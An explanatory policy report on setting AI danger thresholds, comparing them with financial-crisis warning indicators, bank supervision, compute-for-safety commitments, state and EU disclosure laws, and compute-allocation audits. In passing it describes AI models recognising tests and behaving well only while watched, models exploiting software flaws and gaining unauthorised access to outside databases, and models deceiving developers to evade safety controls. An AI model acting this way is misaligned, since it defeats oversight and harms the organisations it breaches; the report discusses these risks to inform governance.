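The alarm sounds for 13.5 models, of which 4, or roughly 30%, are dangerous. The share is this low, even though the test catches four dangerous models in five, because there are 19 harmless models for every dangerous one. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, two-thirds of the same test's alarms would be correct. If only one were dangerous, the figure would be 7.5%. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.2%, but doesn't rule it out.

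The rates in this example are invented. Researchers can't measure real ones because there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with past alarms. Economists, by contrast, have used the record of financial crises to work out which indicators gave warning.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

In the 1990s, the economists Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart helped develop the "signals approach" to predicting crises. Each indicator, such as stock prices, has a threshold, and crossing it counts as a signal. A signal is good if a crisis follows within a set period, often 24 months, and otherwise it is noise. The noise-to-signal ratio compares how readily the alarm sounds in harmless and dangerous cases:

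noise-to-signal ratio = (share of harmless cases flagged) / (share of dangerous cases flagged)

For the test above, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. A lower ratio is better, and an alarm with a ratio of 1 gives no information. Dividing the odds of danger before an alarm by the ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that an untested model is dangerous are 5 to 95, and dividing by 0.125 makes them 40 to 95, a probability of about 30%, as before.

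*Early Warning System* (Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart, 2000) applied the method to 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises in 25 countries. The table gives some of the results.

| Indicator | Type of crisis | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises called | Chance of crisis overall | Chance after a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | Currency | 0.22 | 58% | 27% | 62% |
| Real exchange rate | Banking | 0.35 | 52% | 10% | 24% |
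| Stock prices | Banking | 0.46 | 76% | 12% | 23% |
| Gap between domestic and foreign real interest rates | Banking | 0.73 | 100% | 12% | 16% |
| Domestic credit / GDP | Banking | 0.89 | 46% | 10% | 11% |
| Imports | Banking | 1.75 | 64% | 10% | 6% |

All the indicators they report have ratios above 0.125, so the invented AI test is better than any of them. The interest-rate gap gave a signal before every banking crisis, so a regulator who counted only the crises caught would have ranked it first. But it signalled so often that each signal raised the chance of a crisis by only about four percentage points.

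Ratios calculated from past crises also overstate an indicator's accuracy, because researchers choose the thresholds to fit those crises. Edison extended the method at the US Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, the method's shortcomings include many false alarms and an inability to predict when a crisis will come.

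A warning can also change the outcome it predicts, which makes its accuracy harder to judge. If a developer hears the alarm and repairs its safeguards, the harm never happens and the alarm looks false. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* describes the opposite problem, a self-fulfilling prophecy in which investors who hear that a crisis is likely may cause one by selling. Something similar could happen in AI if a developer learned that a rival was close to a threshold and sped up in response.

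### What each mistake costs

The best alarm level depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that evaluators can set the invented test at three levels:

| Alarm level | Dangerous models caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 95) | Noise-to-signal ratio | Best level if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1.9 | 0.05 | fewer than 3.8 false alarms |
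| Medium | 4 | 9.5 | 0.125 | 3.8 to 28.5 false alarms |
| Low | 5 | 38 | 0.40 | more than 28.5 false alarms |

Moving the alarm from the high level to the medium one catches two more dangerous models and adds 7.6 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing one dangerous model does more harm than 3.8 false alarms. Moving it from medium to low catches one more model and adds 28.5 false alarms.

Kaminsky and her colleagues originally chose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. In this example that is the high level, which misses three of the five dangerous models, so their rule is a poor choice for warning of catastrophes. *Leading indicators of balance of payments crises*, a paper on the Bank of England's website, describes the aim as balancing the risk of missing a crisis against the risk of a false signal. That approach at least requires somebody to decide how much each risk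 matters.

For a single model, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of danger exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1%. One can justify almost any alarm this way by imagining a large enough catastrophe, so *F* matters too. A false alarm that halts a release may cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, much more than one that leads to another week of testing, and 38 such halts would probably discredit the whole system.

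This is a good reason to attach mild responses to low thresholds and severe ones to high thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar idea to the automation of AI research. They aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they look for preparations that are cheap, or useful even if the danger never arrives.

### How early the alarm must sound

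An accurate alarm can still come too late. Suppose a capability doubles every four months, and developers and defenders need eight months to respond. The capability will double twice in that time, so the alarm must sound at a quarter of the dangerous level. If *D* is the doubling time and *L* is the lead time needed, the alarm level as a fraction of the dangerous level is 2<sup>−*L*/*D*</sup>. *L* must include the wait for the next test and the time people take to decide what to do.

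"A quarter of the dangerous level" makes sense only for a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that answers 25% of the questions on a biology test isn't a quarter as dangerous as one that answers them all.

The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time, which Fist and colleagues put at about seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

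| Doubling time | Alarm level needed for eight months' warning | Warning if the alarm stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45% | 14 months |
| 5 months | 33% | 10 months |
| 4 months | 25% | 8 months |
| 2 months | 6% | 4 months |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time before the acceleration was four months, the alarm level needed for eight months' warning would now be between 1.6% and 16% of the dangerous level. That range is too wide for setting a useful alarm, and almost every capable model would probably set off an alarm at the bottom of it.

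Responding faster is often easier than detecting danger earlier. With the four-month doubling time, if officials and companies agreed in advance what to do and cut the response time from eight months to four, the alarm could be set at 50% of the dangerous level instead of 25%. Fewer harmless models would then trigger it.

### Fixed, relative and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is easy to plan for but also easy to game, since a developer knows exactly how far it can go without crossing it. A fixed capability level stays useful for longer than a fixed amount of compute, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute.

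Relative thresholds, such as the AI Act's standard of matching the most advanced models, keep the focus on the leading developers without constant revision. They are more useful to a regulator for deciding which developers to inspect than for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

A moving threshold changes over time according to a rule or judgement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold in a series. OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model.

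OpenAI would base these thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*N* is the number of tokens and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model assigned to the *i*-th token given the preceding tokens. If a model assigns every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Lower values mean better predictions. A developer can calculate perplexity throughout training, and it reaches a ceiling less quickly than a set of hacking tasks does. But it depends on the evaluators' choice of text, and reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to provide most of the information about particular dangers.

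Developers can also change the thresholds in their voluntary policies when keeping them becomes too burdensome. Under an earlier Anthropic policy, if a model reached a certain level, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in binding one company while its competitors raced ahead.

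### One indicator or several

Regulators can raise the alarm when any one indicator crosses its threshold, or only when several do. The results below are for two tests that have the same error rates as the original example and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 95) | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4.0 | 9.5 | 30% |
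| Either of two tests | 4.8 | 18.1 | 21% |
| Both of two tests | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Any two of three tests | 4.5 | 2.7 | 63% |

Raising the alarm when either test is positive catches more of the dangerous models than a single test does, but produces nearly twice as many false alarms. Requiring both tests to be positive reduces false alarms but misses more of the dangerous models. With a third test of the same quality, the two-of-three rule catches more of the dangerous models than a single test and produces fewer false alarms.

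Existing laws use both kinds of rule. The EU's test for systemic risk is an either-or rule, while California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue.

How much combining tests helps depends on how independent they are, and AI tests are unlikely to be independent. If one of the five dangerous models recognises when it is being tested and behaves well throughout, adding more tests of the same kind won't catch it. Three hacking tests also have more in common than a hacking test, a measure of compute and a record of actual incidents do. A regulator would usually gain more from a different kind of evidence than from another benchmark.

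Economists often combine indicators by giving each signal a weight equal to the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. For banking crises, this weights a real exchange rate signal at 2.9 and an imports signal at 0.57. The method uses all the evidence but needs reliable ratios, which nobody has for AI.

### A safety budget tied to a capability index

A post from 19 November 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, illustrates how hard it is to justify a particular number. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by a user called ptd, is a proposal for AI companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The share would rise after that. The index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

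The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. For the index level, ptd compares the damage from the worst nuclear accident, about $700 billion, with the $3 billion to $6 billion lost in a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. A gain of 5 points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so ptd assumes it also doubles the danger. Going from $4.5 billion to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points. Adding these to 169 gives 205.

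ptd admits that the assumption about danger is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the same calculation would give 187. If it doubled every 10 points, it would give 242. At 5 points every four months, the index would reach 187 in a little over a year and 242 in nearly five. There is also no obvious reason why the share of a power station's construction budget spent on safety should be the right share of a company's computing.

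The threshold of 205 also looks late. ptd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, that AI able to outperform top human experts will arrive when the index reaches 210. If the index gains 5 points every four months, the threshold gives four months' warning. Companies that needed eight months to turn extra compute into better safeguards would have to start at 200. ptd calls the figure obviously insufficient and mainly wants to set a precedent for stricter commitments.

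The commitment also doesn't specify how the other 75% is used. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the same 25% for safety in one of its options, but reserves another 70% of compute for outside customers, which would leave at most 5% for improving the models. Under ptd's rule, a company could take the extra safety compute from the share that serves customers, without slowing its capability research.

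*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this choice with an economic model. In the model, taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety research more time to catch up, while taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Which source causes the smaller loss depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid development ends. In Gan's baseline, a programme that takes compute from customers and uses it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The starting risks are assumptions, so these results are weak evidence about the size of the benefit. The result favouring early use is more relevant here, because it counts against waiting until 205.

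Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. Much of it might, since a company could call a project to make its agents more reliable "safety" and sell the result as a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They acknowledge that the most robust definition would count everything a company does as capability research, but that this would remove any incentive to do safety work.

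In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the hours their chips spend on each kind of work. They think simple accounting would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported using 25% of its chip hours for safety might be using as little as 19%.

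### Supervising AI developers like banks

The most detailed attempt to combine indicators, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), draws on a lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors had checked whether each bank was sound but paid too little attention to risks building up across many banks at once. After the crisis, they added "macro-prudential" tools, which address the system as a whole. Mehta argues that AI safety policies still focus mostly on single models and single companies.

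His two-layer system would cover the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than any model on the market and face fewer rules.

Layer A deals with reports and responses. As in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, finders would report to a government coordinator, which would alert defenders. Reports would also cover security breaches and hidden flaws such as backdoors, and each group of defenders would have an agreed plan, which might include isolating a model from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see. For example, if the same way of defeating a model's safeguards worked at two companies within one reporting period, the coordinator would treat this as a sign of a shared weakness.

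For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate them. Neither can currently compel companies to report, so he would begin with a voluntary pilot. He worries that a government might use the reports to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes, and he proposes legal limits on how the reports are used and an expiry date for the scheme.

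Layer B determines how strict a developer's controls should be, using three measures of each model. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far the damage could spread if the model misbehaved:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly sandboxed model would have zero reach and therefore no measured risk, so Mehta sets a small minimum reach for very capable models.

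Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much testing a model has had. Red-teamers are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

CRTH = Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub> × *ι*<sub>*i*</sub> × *α*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *h* is the number of hours an evaluator spends testing, *ι* is the evaluator's independence and *α* is the evaluator's level of access. *α* is 1 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for access only through an ordinary public interface. An hour of testing by the developer's own staff counts for less than an hour by an outsider with the same access, because the staff are less independent.

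The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when people try to trick it or it works on long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta gives no formula for it. A poor result on any of the three measures leads to stricter controls, so, like the "either of two tests" rule, this design should produce more false alarms than one that required the measures to agree.

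Mehta adds a Capability Surge Index (CSI) for the whole industry. It is based on how quickly the leading developers' combined ECAR is growing, which dangerous-capability thresholds models have crossed, and how quickly AI agents are improving on standard tests. Controls would tighten when the index rose quickly and relax during calmer periods. He thinks politicians are more likely to keep rules that sometimes loosen.

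The strictest requirements would apply to Systemically Important AI Institutions, which are developers whose capabilities, share of compute or connections to other systems would make their failure dangerous for everyone. The category is based on how regulators treat the largest banks. A developer's share of compute could therefore bring it under the strictest requirements, but Mehta sets no numerical cut-off for the category.

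### A worked example

Mehta applies the measures to Model X, an imaginary research agent that about 400 employees use inside one of these developers. It was trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its estimated autonomy is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its estimated reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, so that secrecy raises a developer's score, and gets about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This puts Model X in the top tier, which begins at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

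| Testers | Raw hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X needs more testing. It also scores 0.62 for alignment robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer has to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and avoid giving it more users or tools. An independent evaluation must follow before anyone reconsiders the tier.

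Mehta reports no experiment, and every threshold and weight in the example is illustrative. He proposes testing the system with simulated emergencies, such as an insider stealing a model.

In the example, Mehta says that the developer's incomplete disclosure widens the range for autonomy and so pushes Model X into the top tier. But if the developer had disclosed everything about the model's tools, and its autonomy were exactly 0.70, uncertainty about reach would still keep the model in the top tier, because the upper estimate for reach would give 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer in this position would get no lighter treatment for being more open about the tools.

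Developers can also easily meet the testing requirement with the least useful kind of testing. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and its developer could make up the shortfall with 1,373 more hours of testing by its own team. Mehta wants to discount repeated tests of the same weaknesses, which would help if someone could reliably identify the repeats.

The relative scales cause a more serious problem. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score would halve. Even its upper ECAR estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well below the top tier, although the model would be as dangerous as before. And if all developers' agents became twice as autonomous at once, none of their autonomy scores would change. The main component of the Capability Surge Index would therefore miss an industry-wide surge in autonomy, which is the kind of event the index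 is meant to detect. The additional tests in the index might catch it, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be better.

### How well the banking tools have worked

Mehta compares the Capability Surge Index to the credit-to-GDP gap, which bank supervisors use to decide when banks need extra capital. The gap is the difference between a country's credit-to-GDP ratio and that ratio's long-run trend. If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the extra capital requirement starts at a gap of 2 points and reaches its usual maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. Supervisors can depart from this but must explain their decisions. The Capability Surge Index has no comparable scale yet.

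The Basel Committee adopted the credit-to-GDP gap because it had risen before many past banking crises. Its best-known weakness is that the trend is hard to estimate during a boom, so a warning that looks clear afterwards may have been doubtful at the time. Simpler credit measures have a worse record. Goldstein and colleagues found that domestic credit as a share of GDP had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.89 for banking crises, and that a signal raised the probability of a crisis only from 9.8% to 10.9%. Their result doesn't test the gap, which subtracts a trend, and most of their data came from emerging economies before 2000. They also describe contemporary studies that disagreed about whether credit growth predicted banking crises. Economists had dozens of crises to study and still disagreed, so a new AI index with no catastrophes to test it against deserves little confidence as a predictor.

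Results for individual banks are more awkward for Mehta's proposal. Goldstein and colleagues summarise a study of banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela in which the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets had a noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86 and signalled only 7% of the crises, making it worse than useless as a warning. The difference between banks' lending and deposit rates did far better, with a ratio of 0.28 and 73% of crises signalled. Struggling banks had to offer depositors higher interest, which outsiders could see. Mehta models his safety buffers on risk-weighted capital, and he acknowledges that no market continuously reprices the risk of an AI developer.

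Capital can be useful without predicting a crisis, however, because it absorbs losses from any source, including ones nobody foresaw. Some of Mehta's controls work in a similar way, since isolating a model reduces the damage it can do, whatever the cause. Extra testing hours, by contrast, help only if the testers find the problem.

### Gaming the numbers

Banks have strong reasons to understate their risks, because a bank with fewer risk-weighted assets needs less capital. Many calculate the figure with their own models, and some chose assumptions that made it smaller. The Basel Committee responded with an output floor. A bank must now count at least 72.5% of the figure that the standard method produces:

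risk-weighted assets = max(bank's own figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion instead of $4 billion.

Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the standard figure and the developer's own, and audits with penalties for serious misreporting. He does not specify a percentage for the AI floor, but copying Basel's 72.5% would be a mistake. If the standard tables gave Model X an ECAR of 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and its developer claimed 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>, that floor would bring the official figure to 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and take the model out of the top tier. A small understatement brings a bank little benefit because its capital requirement changes gradually with its assets, but in a tiered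 system it can remove a whole set of controls.

Mehta also warns that if developers know stricter rules will begin at a certain capability, they might hurry to reach it first or conceal their progress. He would therefore base most requirements on recent trends, measured over weeks or a few quarters, so that no single release changes much. A dangerous test result could still trigger tighter controls immediately. This combination is probably right, since trends are harder to manipulate but slow to show a sudden jump.

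### Where the comparison breaks down

Mehta acknowledges several differences between banks and AI developers. A bank's assets and liabilities have to balance, so auditors can check them, whereas no accounting rule ties a model's measured capability to anything else. Credit booms develop over years and AI capabilities over weeks or quarters, so AI supervisors have less time to think. Banking authorities also needed decades of compulsory reporting before they could measure how closely banks were connected. In a financial panic, a central bank can lend money to stop the collapse, but nobody has an equivalent emergency measure for a harmful AI system that has already spread.

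He raises the objection that his ratios and tiers could make guesswork look rigorous and falsely reassure people. He answers that the measures are provisional and that exercises would show which ones fail. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but a simulated emergency mostly tests how people respond. It can't establish whether an ECAR of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> marks a dangerous model, or how many harmless models would score as high.

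The reporting layer depends much less on these estimates. If the same attack defeats two developers' safeguards, a coordinator can warn other developers the same day without calculating anyone's Compute-at-Risk.

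## What developers must disclose

A coordinator like the one Mehta describes can pass on only what companies tell it. By early December 2026, the EU and three American states had laws that together require frontier developers to disclose their safety plans, their models' capabilities, the risks of models they use internally, and safety incidents. The EU also requires notice of training compute. None of these laws requires a company to disclose the total compute it controls or how it divides that compute, so anyone measuring compute concentration still relies on estimates such as Epoch AI's.

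| What the developer discloses | Source of the duty | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California | The public | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days |
| Safety framework | EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 5 business days after adoption or update |
| That a model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 52 | European Commission | 2 weeks |
| A new model's capabilities and risks | California | The public | By release |
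| A new model's capabilities and risks | EU Code of Practice | AI Office | By release |
| Risks from internal use | California | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Safety incidents | California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Safety incidents | New York (from 2027) | State regulator | 72 hours |
| Safety incidents | Illinois | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours, to police or a safety authority, if lives are at risk |
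| Safety incidents | EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | Illinois (from 2028) | Public summary; full report to the state on request | Yearly; summary within 30 days |

Most of the American duties apply only to the largest companies, under the compute and revenue thresholds described earlier. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it still has to meet the AI Act's less specific duties.

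### California's template

Under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has become dangerous and what it will do if so. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, it must also publish any changes to the framework within 30 days. It must publish a transparency report for each new model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists the report's contents, which include the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The list does not include training compute, although the law uses compute to determine which companies must write the report.

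Developers send summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public does not see them. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). AISI estimates that the length of hacking task that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would grow by more than half between one summary and the next. Illinois has a similar rule, under which the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains.

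### Notification and reporting in Europe

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of the developer learning that it will. The second condition matters more because, without it, a training run on a tenth of OpenAI's estimated fleet could reach ten times the threshold before the notice was due.

Under the Code of Practice, signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each systemic-risk model. They only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce risk. The AI Office therefore receives more detail than California's government does, although the public may get less information in Europe than in California.

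The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is a sensible way to balance speed and accuracy, because the first report can be incomplete.

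### When an incident counts

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. Illinois gives them 72 hours, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A company in Illinois would therefore find it harder to delay its report by continuing to investigate.

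The definition of an incident matters more than either deadline. According to the National Law Review, California's "critical safety incidents" include unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a loss of control that results in death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. SB 53 reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model could break into another company's network and read its files without meeting any of these conditions.

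The Institute for Progress, which published Fist and colleagues' recommendations, concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports on a post in which OpenAI asked California to widen its law. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

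### Who checks the reports

SB 53 does not require audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state can enforce the law only through press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if their employer retaliates, but they can report only what someone in the company has noticed.

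Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must keep the full report for the life of the model plus five years.

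Law firms describe these audits differently. Crowell & Moring says the auditor examines the model's risks and safeguards, whereas Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a compliance audit. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will learn little if the framework is vague, and most of the frameworks SaferAI assessed had almost no numerical thresholds.

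Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think the top two are not yet feasible. An Illinois audit in 2028 will therefore probably catch carelessness more reliably than fraud. The developer will also choose its auditor, so Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an official body to supervise the auditors.

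One recently signed California law establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and another creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). OpenAI has announced that it will voluntarily allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

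### Carnegie's study of SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026, reviews the year since SB 53 passed. Ziosi and colleagues find that risks which were hypothetical when California wrote the law have since been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

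The study treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation disputes that this verification exists. The group has the stronger argument as far as the statute goes, because California can punish a false statement but has no routine way to find one.

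The study largely accepts this point and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, such as how detailed the published frameworks must be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones.

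Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in what developers must disclose. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives the incident reports.

Eight days after the study appeared, Governor Newsom published more far-reaching recommendations from his own expert group. Random Lengths News reports that the group wants the state to set baseline safety standards, expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The existing duties remain in force until the legislature changes them.

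### How a company divides its compute

Total compute is a poor guide to how fast a company is likely to improve its models, because companies can devote different shares of it to research. A company that uses 40% of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research has 680,000 for research, while a company that uses 64% of its 1.2 million has 768,000.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate their compute and that outside auditors check these reports. He argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development depends on such reports, even plans that never mention compute. For example, a company that promised to wait three months before using each new model internally could break that promise on unmonitored chips without outsiders knowing.

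A week later, Dean and Larsen published a method for producing the figures. The company first logs every job on its chips in a database, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and, for most jobs, the user or account. Research entries also list the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for customer use list the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the results. They also include transcripts, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep them.

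The company then converts chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Without this step, it could understate its research by running it on faster chips. For example, 1,000 chip-hours of research on Google's TPUv7 and 1,000 chip-hours of customer service on H100s look like an equal split. But a TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so research takes 70% of the computing power (2.3/3.3). Outsiders can compare companies only if they all use the same conversion rates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) aims for consistency across companies and jurisdictions, and also aims to close loopholes and avoid discouraging safety work.

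Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The table shows their two example disclosures, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
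| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish such a breakdown about every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

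If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were really going to capability research, the random sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be 45% in each report, but with 26 reports a year, the samples would be very unlikely to miss the research every time. However, the sample works only if the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise the research.

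### The 6% error and its conditions

Dean and Larsen's estimate of a 6% error assumes auditing measures beyond this basic method, and they reached it by reasoning rather than by running a trial. They say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of six percentage points could also undermine the suggested cap of 15% of compute for capability research, because a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

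Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes that a company could use without lying. It could have capability research done on computers outside the scope of its log, perhaps by paying a partner for the results, or it could classify capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they do neither, so that using either loophole would require a false statement. They also acknowledge that executives might deceive the auditor and that employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

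To give the figures legal weight, developers would, under the proposal, first include them in the frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later report them in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law. Liability for the figures would give chief executives a strong reason to check them.

### Checking workloads from outside

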